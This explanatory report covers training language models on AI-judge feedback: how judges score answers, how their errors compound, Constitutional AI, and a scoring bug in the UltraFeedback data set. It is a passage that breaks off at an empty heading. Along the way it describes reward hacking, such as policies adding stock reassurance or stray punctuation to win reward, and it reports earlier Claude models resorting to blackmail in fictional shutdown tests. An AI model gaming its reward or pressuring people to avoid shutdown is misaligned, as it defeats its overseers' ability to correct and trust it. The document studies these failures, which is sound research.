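# Training one AI system on another's feedback: added complexity and failure modes

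## How one AI system supplies training feedback to another

Developers train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, then learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to prompts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces those human judgments with AI judgments.

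AI feedback is appealing largely because it is cheaper than human feedback. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a language model could compare two summaries for about $0.06, against $0.67 for a human annotator. AI judges can also assess things that a program cannot check, such as the quality of the reasoning in a legal memo. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a language model for legal and research work, lists about twice as many rewards from AI judges as rewards that a program can verify.

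The policy is the model being trained. The judge is any AI system that scores or compares the policy's answers to provide training feedback. It may be a general-purpose language model with grading instructions in its prompt, or a reward model, which developers train on preference labels to output a single number for an answer. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person or a model judged better.

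### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a prompt asks what side effects iron tablets can have. The figures in this example are made up, but the procedure follows the one Zhang, Li and colleagues used to train small language models on medical and scientific questions (*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, 2026).

The policy first writes several answers to a prompt, which differ because sampling is partly random. Zhang and colleagues drew eight per prompt, but the example here uses four to keep the arithmetic short.

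The judge then marks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. In this example, an answer should mention stomach upset (weight 2), suggest taking the tablet with food if that happens (weight 1), and advise asking a pharmacist about other medicines (weight 1). The judge checks one criterion at a time. It receives the prompt, the answer and the criterion, and returns a short explanation with a verdict of true or false.

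A program turns the verdicts into a reward by adding up the weights of the criteria that the answer met and dividing by the sum of all the positive weights. An answer that mentions only stomach upset gets a reward of 2/4 = 0.5.

Next, the rewards become training pressure. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers per prompt and rewards each relative to its group. The advantage of an answer is

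A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from the whole group. With rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.354, so the best answer gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.354 = +1.41.

Finally, the training program changes the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. The program limits how much a single update can change the policy. The cycle then starts again with another prompt.

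The last two columns below show the same group after one mistake: the judge wrongly credits answer D with mentioning stomach upset.

| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage | Reward after the mistake | Advantage after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all three | 1.0 | +1.41 | 1.0 | +1.73 |
| B | stomach upset only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| C | food and pharmacist | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
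| D | none | 0 | −1.41 | 0.5 | −0.58 |

One wrong verdict has changed all four advantages. The judge scored B and C correctly, but training now makes them less likely because their advantages depend on D's score.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in the judge's scoring. Rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 produce the same advantages as 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, even if the small gaps are only noise. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which used GRPO to train a judge, subtracts the mean but skips the division for this reason. When every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

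### Three common arrangements

Lee and colleagues used the oldest design, in which AI preference labels train a reward model. They gave a large Google model, PaLM 2 L, a text with two candidate summaries and asked which was better. They derived a graded label, such as 60/40, from the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2". They repeated this with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the results. A smaller reward model then learned from the labels. When a label picks one answer outright, training minimises −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. During reinforcement learning, only the reward model scores answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had earlier trained a reward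 model on a mixture of human and AI preferences.

A prompted judge can also score answers directly, without a reward model. Lee and colleagues asked a language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10, then averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If it puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the score is 7.5. Human annotators preferred summaries from the policy trained this way 60% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model had learned from a labeller of the same size. The drawback is that the judge has to run on every answer during training. The rubric marking in the iron-tablet example is a more detailed form of direct scoring.

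Judging is easier with a reference answer, because the judge only has to decide whether two answers agree. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on factual questions this way, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. An answer earned a reward of 1 if GPT-4o judged it correct and 0 otherwise. The paper warns that a less capable judge may accept long answers that are wrong. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a graded version, in which the reward is the probability the judge assigns to a "correct" verdict.

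Human raters are slower and more expensive than any of these methods, and they are an imperfect standard. On the summaries that Lee and colleagues used, human annotators agreed with one another about 73–77% of the time, while the AI labeller agreed with the human preference on 78.0% of pairs. This comparison somewhat overstates the labeller's performance, because the test kept only pairs on which the annotators had been confident. Agreement rates also do not capture the effect of using a single judge, which applies the same habits to every answer in the training run, whereas habits vary across a group of raters.

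A rule-based check, such as matching a number or running a program against tests, gives the same result every time and takes almost no computation, but it still fails in narrower ways. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that a parser can misread a correct mathematical answer and that software tests never cover everything. Developers often mix the methods. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba used rules for matters such as format, a judge with a reference answer where strict rules would reject correct answers in an unexpected form, and a reward model trained on human preferences for questions with no reference answer.

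### What the second system adds

A rule-based check may be a few lines of code, but an AI judge has several parts that someone must choose and maintain, and each can fail in its own way.

- The weights come in versions. If the judge runs behind a company's interface, the company may replace the model partway through a training run, and the same answer then earns a different score. Lee and colleagues caution that the PaLM 2 models on Google Cloud are subject to change. In *SLCA-GRPO* (2026), the researchers kept the judge's weights frozen throughout training.
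- The prompt can make a good model judge badly. When Lee and colleagues added eight worked examples to their detailed prompt, agreement with human preferences on summaries fell from 77.4% to 69.8%.
- The output parser, the code that extracts a verdict from the judge's text, may turn a garbled reply into an undeserved reward. The *SLCA-GRPO* researchers assign a conservative default score in such cases. The Indic model's developers tackled the fault at its source: while training their judge, they gave any unreadable verdict a reward of −8, lower than the worst readable verdict could earn.
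- The score scale may be too coarse to separate the answers. Zhang and colleagues replaced true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, and tied rewards became less common in all eight of their settings.
- The training data of a reward model may carry the labeller's quirks. The smallest PaLM 2 model picked the same position in 56% of pairs after Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, nearly always the second position. For those pairs, a label from a single ordering would have revealed little about the summaries.
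- The serving hardware may fail to return a score in time. If the training program records the missing score as zero, it punishes an answer that nobody judged. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on models that carry out tasks with software tools, the developers discard answers affected by such timeouts.
- The judge's own evaluation may rest on labels that are wrong, or on an average that hides which way the judge errs.

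Two rates show which kind of error a judge tends to make. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad answers that it accepts. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each assess 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. The lenient judge accepts 90 of the good and 30 of the bad, while the strict judge accepts 70 and 10. Both are right on 160 of the 200, and both have the same Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR = 0.6, which measures how well a judge separates good answers from bad. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information, which is why J matters in the mathematics of noisy rewards. But the lenient judge rewards three times as many bad answers, a difference that neither accuracy nor J shows. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight real judges and finds the same pattern,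 with false-positive and false-negative rates that differ substantially at similar overall scores.

A seemingly harmless way to reduce the number of calls to an AI judge can bias its verdicts. When Zhang and colleagues asked for verdicts on a whole rubric in one call instead of making a separate call for each criterion, their smaller judge became more permissive. It accepted more of the criteria that answers had met, but also more of those they had not.

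Even a judge with every part in order may score an unchanged answer differently on a second call. The Thomson developers measure this before training. They score each answer several times under identical settings and call the variance among those repeated scores noise. The variance across different answers to one prompt, with one call each, contains that noise plus any real differences between the answers. Subtracting leaves the signal:

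SNR² = (variance across answers / variance across repeated calls) − 1

If the first variance is 0.03 and the second 0.01, SNR² is 2, so the real differences have twice the variance of the noise. A value of zero means the judge's apparent preferences are all chance. The developers found this ratio useful for predicting whether a reward would improve during training. They use it to reject candidates because experts cannot review the judge again every time the prompt, rubric, model or settings change. The ratio detects only inconsistency, so a judge that always overrates long answers would pass.

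### How errors combine

When AI labels train a reward model, the answers pass through two imperfect systems in a row. An illustrative calculation shows the effect. Say that the labeller is right on 80% of pairs and the reward model reproduces its labels 85% of the time. The reward model is right when it copies a right label, or when it fails to copy a wrong one. If the two kinds of error are independent, that happens on

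0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.68 + 0.03 = 71% of pairs.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the reward model's failures to copy the labeller are independent of the labeller's errors. If the 15% of labels it fails to copy are all wrong, the reward model keeps every right label, corrects most of the wrong ones, and is right 95% of the time. If those labels are all right, its accuracy drops to 65%. Its accuracy could fall anywhere between these figures with the same labeller accuracy (80%) and copying rate (85%).

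Whether a reward model reproduces the AI labeller's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. A reward model trained on many examples can average out random errors because they have no pattern. But it can learn a consistent mistake, such as favouring confident wording, as well as it learns any other pattern. On summaries, Lee and colleagues report 78.0% agreement with human preferences for their labeller and 74.2% for the reward model trained on its labels. They measured the two on different sets of pairs, so the gap does not show how much accuracy was lost in training the reward model.

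Adding another judge also helps less when judges share errors. Two judges that are each wrong on 20% of answers would both be wrong on only 4% if their errors were independent, but on 20% if they made the same mistakes. Studies have measured substantial overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, about 5% of the test, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges of two different kinds also erred in the same places.

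The overlap can also include the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests that used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judge marked wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistake, and it tended to inflate the scores of weaker models, especially those from its own provider. In training, such a judge would reward the policy for mistakes they share.

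### Why a good test score may not produce a good policy

Developers usually check a judge on a fixed set of answers with known labels. During training, the judge scores different answers, because the policy's outputs keep changing.

Shang and colleagues analysed how reward errors affect training in a simplified mathematical model. In its simplest case, training changes the policy's preference for each answer at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, so a wrong reward for an answer that the policy almost never writes has almost no effect. A wrong reward can even help. If the policy often produces mediocre answers and seldom excellent ones, accurate middling rewards may keep it near the mediocre answers for a long time, while undeservedly low rewards drive it away from them. Accuracy on a test set counts all these errors equally. When the researchers weighted errors by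 the harm that their theory predicts, the resulting measure usually correlated better with the quality of trained Llama, OLMo and Qwen models than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Training changes the probability of each answer, so a rare error can become more common. Many training methods include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that, with such a penalty, the best policy under a given reward is an exponentially reweighted copy of the starting one. Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

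Suppose the judge overrates one kind of answer by 0.5 and scores everything else correctly. If that kind makes up 1% of the starting policy's output, the judge is 99% accurate on that output. For simplicity, assume that all answers deserve equal rewards and that β is 0.1. Training to the optimum then multiplies the weight of the overrated kind by e⁵, about 148, and raises its share of the output from 1% to 60%. The judge is unchanged but now wrong about most of the answers it scores. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward through flaws in the scoring instead of by doing the task better. Lee and colleagues call a reward model in this position "stale" because it was trained on answers from an earlier version of the policy. Retraining it on fresh answers helps but takes time.

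*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the policy trained with it. Lee and colleagues found such a gap when they compared two reward models for summaries. One agreed with human preferences on 77.9% of test pairs and the other on 74.2%, but human evaluators preferred the summaries of the policy trained with the less accurate reward model 59% of the time. This comparison covers only two policies, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

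In a broader comparison, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and found that its ratings from 0 to 10 were less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four settings. Policies trained on the ratings still scored higher than those trained on the verdicts in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because a finer scale produces fewer ties when the group-relative advantage is calculated, so the policy learns from more prompts. However, many of the differences were small, and the policies had fewer than two billion parameters.

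Newer tests try to measure what training will use. *AgentOmnia* argues that accuracy is not enough for choosing a reward model. It also checks whether the model ranks the answers within a group correctly, how often an advantage has the wrong sign or size, and whether repeated scores agree. A candidate must reach a minimum on every measure, so that a strong average cannot hide one serious fault.

Yang and colleagues group public tests of this kind under the heading "feedback fidelity". RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four answers to unseen prompts. RM-Bench changes the style of answers but keeps their meaning, which exposes a judge that rewards length or formatting. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers from sources that allow the answers to be checked. PPE tests whether a reward model's scores on such measures predict the results of training.

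None of these replaces a reference check, in which developers compare the judge's scores with a separate measure of quality that training does not use as reward. Some studies use a stronger judge for that measure. Yang and colleagues warn that the check becomes circular if the final evaluation uses a judge from the same family as the training judge, and they recommend an unrelated judge, a sample of human ratings or something a program can verify. Zhang and colleagues' experiments only partly meet that standard. Their final grader was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of GPT-OSS-20B, and the 0-to-10 scale showed its clearest advantage in the runs where GPT-OSS-20B was the training judge. Some of that advantage may come from tendencies that the two models share.

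## Constitutional AI and its successors: what replacing human raters added

Most later work on AI feedback follows a pattern set by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that declines harmful requests, without asking people to label harmful answers. They objected to human labels on practical grounds, because crowdworkers had rewarded the company's previous assistant for dodging sensitive questions. It learned to reply "I can't answer that", and could keep evading questions for the rest of a conversation.

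In Constitutional AI, people still judged which answers were helpful. For harmlessness, they supplied only a short list of principles, called the constitution, and a few worked examples.

### Phase one: critique, revision and imitation

The process starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained by RLHF for helpfulness alone, so it would help with almost anything. When asked to help get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends a made-up hacking app. The program then prompts the assistant to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it writes a critique about privacy and the law. When prompted to rewrite the answer, it advises against the hack. The researchers ran this cycle of critique and rewriting four times per prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time.

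Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a pretrained model generated another 140,335. Each of these 182,831 prompts had four revised answers, about 731,000 in total. The researchers added two ordinary answers for each of 135,296 helpfulness prompts and used all of these answers for supervised fine-tuning of a pretrained model.

Even at this stage, the assistant sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, which the researchers fixed by showing it correctly formatted examples. The critiques were also often inaccurate or overstated. In the fourth critique of a conversation about stealing from a grocery store, the assistant objected that frank talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nothing in the conversation suggests that the user is a child. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Large models did about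 as well when they skipped the critique, so the critiques, though easy to read, were a poor guide to why the answers improved.

### Phase two: labels, a reward model and reinforcement learning

The fine-tuned model next wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge, normally a pretrained model, received the conversation, the two answers as options A and B, and one principle drawn from a second set of 16. Under one of these principles, the judge had to choose the less harmful answer, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The judge's probabilities for A and B became a graded preference label.

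This produced 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model (a "preference model" in the paper) on these and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness. They then used the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning on the earlier prompts and about 965,000 new ones that a model had written.

Counting the models shows how far this is from a single judge scoring a single policy.

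| Model | Source of its training signal | Job in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Large body of text | Writes prompts, judges pairs, serves as a starting point |
| Helpfulness reward model | Human labels | Trains the helpful assistant |
| Helpful assistant | Helpfulness reward model | Writes answers, critiques and revisions; judges pairs in one variant |
| Fine-tuned model | Revisions and helpful answers | Writes the pairs; starts reinforcement learning |
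| Mixed reward model | AI and human labels | Scores answers during reinforcement learning |
| Final policy | Mixed reward model | Becomes the finished assistant |

Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants in conversation rated the constitutional policies as more harmless than policies trained on human harmlessness labels, with little loss of helpfulness. This comparison does not isolate the effect of AI labels, because the policies differed in other ways. The crowdworkers were told to prefer an engaged answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, but the human labels used in training were collected without that instruction and probably favoured evasion. The policy trained on those labels also started reinforcement learning from a plain pretrained model, whereas the constitutional policy started from the model produced in phase one. Better instructions and a better starting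 point may each explain part of the difference.

### Faults in the labels and their patches

Bai and colleagues also tried a judge that reasons step by step before choosing. Reasoning made large models more accurate on a test of 438 answer pairs, but the judge usually picked a winner in its written reasoning, so the probability it then gave was close to 0 or 1 even when neither answer was clearly better. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. To reduce this, the researchers clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a fixed range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20–80% helped slightly, and 40–60% helped more.

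The arithmetic of the reward model shows why such a crude fix can work. To match a label of probability p exactly, a reward model must score the preferred answer above the other by

r₁ − r₂ = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A label of 0.99 requires a reward gap of about 4.6 between the two answers, while a label of 0.60 requires about 0.41. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model exponentiates this gap. With a penalty strength β of 1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by 99 for the first label and by 1.5 for the second. Clamping doesn't correct a wrong verdict, but it limits the verdict's effect on training. It also gives a mild preference of 0.65 and a near-certain one of 0.99 the same label.

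Training for too long caused a different problem. Some policies became harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, and others added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies. One policy, asked whether white people are superior to other races, rejected the idea and then assured the user that they were worthy exactly as they are. This is an early case of reward hacking against AI feedback. Warm language had presumably won enough comparisons that the reward model scored it highly regardless of context. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, which seemed to help.

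The Constitutional AI paper also found that drawing a random principle for each label gave steadier reward-model scores than using one principle throughout. With 16 principles, a quirk in how the judge responds to one principle's wording affects only about a sixteenth of the labels, but random drawing would not remove a quirk that the judge shows under every wording.

The evidence for most of these patches is limited. Bai and colleagues describe the improvements as qualitative. People found the stock phrases by reading the policy's answers, so human inspection was still necessary even with fewer human labels.

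### How the results depend on the judge

Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison of human and AI labels. They trained policies on three tasks from the same small model, PaLM 2 XS, changing little except who labelled the pairs. On summaries, human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy to the SFT baseline 71% of the time, and the human-feedback policy to the same baseline 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. On the third task, evaluators marked 88% of the AI-feedback policy's answers as harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for SFT.

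Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, which explains part of their gain. Adjusting for length reduced their win rates from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%. Both also learned to end summaries with stray full stops and spaces, possibly another case of reward hacking. Lee and colleagues removed these symbols with a program before the evaluators saw the text, so the win rates do not reflect them.

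Changing the size of the labeller changed both the number of errors and their direction:

| Labeller | Agreement with human preferences | Chose the same position after a swap | Position favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |

If a team replaced the large labeller with the next size down and showed each pair in only one order, the bias in its data would reverse, but agreement would fall by only four points.

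Policy quality fell less than label quality. With the smallest labeller, agreement fell by 15 points, but evaluators still preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, and the difference from 71% was not statistically significant. This is probably because the researchers averaged the labels from both orders. When a labeller picks the second answer regardless of content, the two verdicts largely cancel and leave a label near 50/50, which has little effect on the reward model instead of training it to prefer the wrong answer.

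A technique that improves one AI judge does not always improve another. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement by sampling five chains of reasoning and averaging the verdicts. When Lee and colleagues averaged the verdicts from 16 chains, agreement with human preferences fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how random the sampling was.

Direct scoring, which skips the reward model, also did better. Its summaries beat the baseline 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same small labeller's choices between pairs were used to train a reward model. The researchers suspect that the reward model loses information and becomes outdated, but some of the gain may come from the labeller's different task, which was to rate one summary instead of choosing between two.

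### The teacher that inflated the gain

Open-source developers quickly adopted AI feedback, usually by fine-tuning a model on another model's answers and then training it on preferences from GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" identified a mismatch in the usual recipe. The example answers in ShareGPT, a popular data set, came from GPT-3.5, while the preferences came from the stronger GPT-4. Comparing the model before and after the feedback step therefore mixed the effect of training on feedback with the effect of introducing GPT-4.

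To separate them, the researchers took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT and several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. For the feedback pipeline, they fine-tuned each model on 10% of the prompts and used the other 90% for preference training. They mainly used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. The alternative was fine-tuning alone, on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with an older GPT-3 model's on 805 new instructions.

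For most base models fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, further training on GPT-4's feedback raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points. But supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone worked as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the preferences, the feedback step added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

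A simulation in the same paper offers one explanation. It has 100 possible answers, a teacher whose answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality, and a student whose answers cluster around the 40th. Feedback on pairs of the student's answers improves the student, but imitating the teacher gives a higher average reward. This happens even though the preference labels come from the true reward function, because the student's pairs contain almost no excellent answers to reward.

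Imitation may also take less compute. People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, but a language model has to process the prompt and both answers to compare them, which can take more compute than generating an answer.

These results support only a narrow case against AI feedback. GPT-4 was both the teacher and the final evaluator, so a model that had picked up GPT-4's style may have had an advantage. The tests measured how well models follow instructions, and Sharma and colleagues accept that AI feedback may be useful for teaching safe behaviour. A frontier laboratory also may not have a stronger model whose answers it can use for SFT. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues on helpful dialogue, the model that gave the scores was the same checkpoint as the starting policy, and human evaluators still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. That result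 is hard to explain by a hidden stronger teacher. The design is similar to later self-rewarding training, in which a model judges its own answers over repeated rounds.

### Deciding which model caused the improvement

Each model in a chain affects the data that reaches the next, so a better final policy does not show which part of the chain was responsible. The GPT-3.5 mismatch is one example of this difficulty.

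Sharma and colleagues found two more possible explanations for how useful AI feedback appears to be, the base model and the training algorithm. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 7B on preference pairs built from each other's answers. Mistral's win rate was 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's, while Llama's was 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's. The base model therefore mattered far more than which model's answers the judge had compared. DPO improved Mistral by 14.4 points, but reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, which is closer to Anthropic's design, added at most 3.4. That reward model matched GPT-4's preference on 84% of validation pairs. The researchers suspect that their limited computing budget held the result down, which would make compute another explanation.

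Testing replacements one part at a time can mislead when the parts interact. GPT-4's preferences were valuable when the model had first been trained on GPT-3.5's example answers, but nearly worthless when it had been trained on GPT-4's own. A developer who tested only one of those combinations would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because five replaceable parts with two options each already require 32 training runs.

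### Three different targets

Bai and colleagues used a constitution partly to make the goal of training easier to inspect, since people can read 16 principles but not 180,000 labels. In phase two, however, the policy never trains on the principles directly. The pipeline distils what the paper calls "LM interpretations of a set of principles" into a reward model, and the policy trains against that model. The principles, the language model's interpretations of them, and the reward model can therefore favour different responses.

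The written principle expresses what its human writers intended, as far as the wording allows. The judge interprets the principle through the choices it makes with that wording in its prompt. The reward model is a scoring function fitted to those choices. It receives a conversation and an answer but no principle, so it learns a blend of the judge's responses to all 16 principles.

Under the principle about a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person, the judge might treat comforting language as a sign of friendliness and slightly prefer answers that contain it. The reward model may then learn to score comforting phrases higher, even in conversations where the judge would rate them as out of place. The policy then learns to use them everywhere because they raise its reward. This is a guess at how the stock reassurance arose, but it shows how steps that each look reasonable can produce behavior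 that nobody specified.

The principles don't determine everything the reward model learns. Its scores had to balance harmlessness against helpfulness, and its training data contained about 57% AI harmlessness labels and 43% human helpfulness labels. No principle sets that ratio, but it may affect how readily the policy refuses requests.

The gap also complicates repairs. If the principle is badly worded, the developers can edit it, but the edit doesn't affect the reward model until they relabel the data and retrain the model. If the judge misreads a good principle, they can replace the judge or reword the principle until the judge makes the right choices. Bai and colleagues reworded principles to stop the policy from overreacting. Rewording makes the constitution partly a prompt tuned to one judge, and a different judge may interpret it differently. If the reward model has copied the judge's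 choices inaccurately, rewording the principle may not help. Scoring answers directly removes the copying step, and rubric-based rewards split the judge's assessment into separate marks that people can check, but both still depend on how the judge understands the words.

### Training with written principles since 2025

Anthropic still trains with a constitution, but the document and its uses have changed. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was part of the model's training (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Anthropic published the full version in January 2026. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, say it is 20,000 words long and discuss its role in both supervised and reinforcement learning.

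Anthropic says it replaced its list of standalone principles because models need reasons in order to apply values to new situations, though it kept fixed rules for a few high-stakes cases. Claude now uses the constitution to write documents, conversations and model answers for training, and to rank possible responses. The company calls the text both a statement of ideals and "a useful artifact for training", and warns of a "gap between intention and reality".

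*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why earlier Claude models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where an engineer was about to shut them down. The researchers considered three causes: safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills had generalised badly, or safety training had left a gap. They changed the training stages separately. Improving only the fine-tuning examples helped, and so did adding documents about good AI behaviour before an otherwise unchanged fine-tuning stage. Misbehaviour also continued to decline during reinforcement learning. They concluded that the gap was largely to blame, because nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat without software tools. The 2022 pipeline lacked this kind of attribution work, though most of the 2026 experiments used Anthropic's small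 and mid-sized models.

Critique and revision are still used, in a new form. In the most efficient data set, a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, Claude drafts a reply, and Claude then rewrites it, referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour on the tests rose from about 1% to 19%. Removing a separate step that polished the prompts raised it only to 2%, which was within the margin of error.

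In an earlier attempt, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned on about 10,000 transcripts that a prompted judge had screened for good behaviour, which cut the rate from 22% to 15%. Screening with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. The researchers believe this model was poorly calibrated on appropriate behaviour for an AI using tools. They list "finding a way to ensure rewards are consistent with the constitution" among the problems their methods do not solve.

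## The UltraFeedback scoring fault: wrong labels that did not stop training

The bad labels in Constitutional AI came from the judge's own preferences. UltraFeedback, a widely used open data set of AI feedback, had a different problem. It recorded a score of 10 out of 10 for some answers that GPT-4 had harshly criticized.

### What GPT-4 produced

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public data sets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from weak open models to GPT-4. This gave 255,864 answers.

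GPT-4 then assessed every answer in two ways. In one, it received all four answers to a prompt together and gave each answer separate ratings from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a short rationale. In the other, it received a single answer, wrote a critique in the role of a teacher, and ended the critique with an overall score from 1 to 10, which a program then had to extract.

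*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, used UltraFeedback to train a small chat model. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5, then applied DPO to pairs of UltraFeedback answers. For each prompt, they labelled the highest-scoring answer "chosen" and a random one of the other three "rejected". Their model, Zephyr, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of 10. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with ten times as many parameters, scored 6.86.

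### A score of 1 stored as 10

In November 2023, the data annotation company Argilla tried to improve on Zephyr by improving its data. According to Argilla's *Introducing Notus*, the staff sorted the chosen answers by score, read the ones at the top, and found that many were much worse than their scores implied. When they displayed GPT-4's critiques next to the scores, they found harsh criticism of answers with very high scores.

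An Argilla developer, dvsrepo (2023), wrote in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that answers with the lowest score, 1 or less, had ended up with "10 or 8.0 or 7.5 who knows!" Two critiques quoted in the discussion describe such answers. One answer should have opened a customer-service chat for the bank Wells Fargo but was empty. Another should have turned a scientific fact into a question but offered help with other queries instead.

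Argilla's notes do not identify the code that caused this, so the following explanation is a guess based on the numbers. If GPT-4 sometimes wrote "8/10", a program that evaluated the fraction would get 0.8, and a programmer might have added a rule multiplying any score of 1 or less by ten. The rule would correctly turn 0.8 into 8 and 0.75 into 7.5, but it would also turn a genuine 1 into a 10. This would fit a later observation in the same discussion that answers with very negative critiques and stored scores from 8 to just under 10 looked "mostly ok".

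The number of affected records is also uncertain. Argilla first reported hundreds, then about 2,000. A second developer found a roughly similar number to the larger figure by running a sentiment classifier on the critique of each prompt's top-scored answer. About 1,800 answers had a score of 10 and a negative critique, and the developer thought most of them needed correcting. But the classifier labeled the critique of the empty Wells Fargo answer positive with 99% confidence, so the search must have missed some faulty records.

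### How a small fault reached the top of the data

Two thousand wrong scores are less than 1% of the 255,864 in the data set, but they affected about 3% of the training pairs. For each pair, Zephyr's developers used the highest-scored of four answers as the "chosen" one and drew the "rejected" one from the other three. Suppose four answers deserve 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the fault turns the 1 into a 10. The worst answer is now the chosen one, and any answer drawn as "rejected" is better. If the fault had instead turned the 7 into a 1, the answer with 6 would have been chosen and little would have changed.

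The fault was concentrated among the highest scores. About 10,000 prompts had a top score of roughly 9 or more, and the 1,800 suspicious records make up 18% of those.

The second developer also measured the correlation between the scores of the top-scored answers and the tone of their critiques. Across nearly all prompts it was +0.35, as one would expect from a noisy but working data set. Among the 10,000 with the highest scores it was −0.60, meaning that higher scores tended to come with more negative critiques, a pattern that a single check on the whole data set would have missed.

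### Why nothing looked wrong during training

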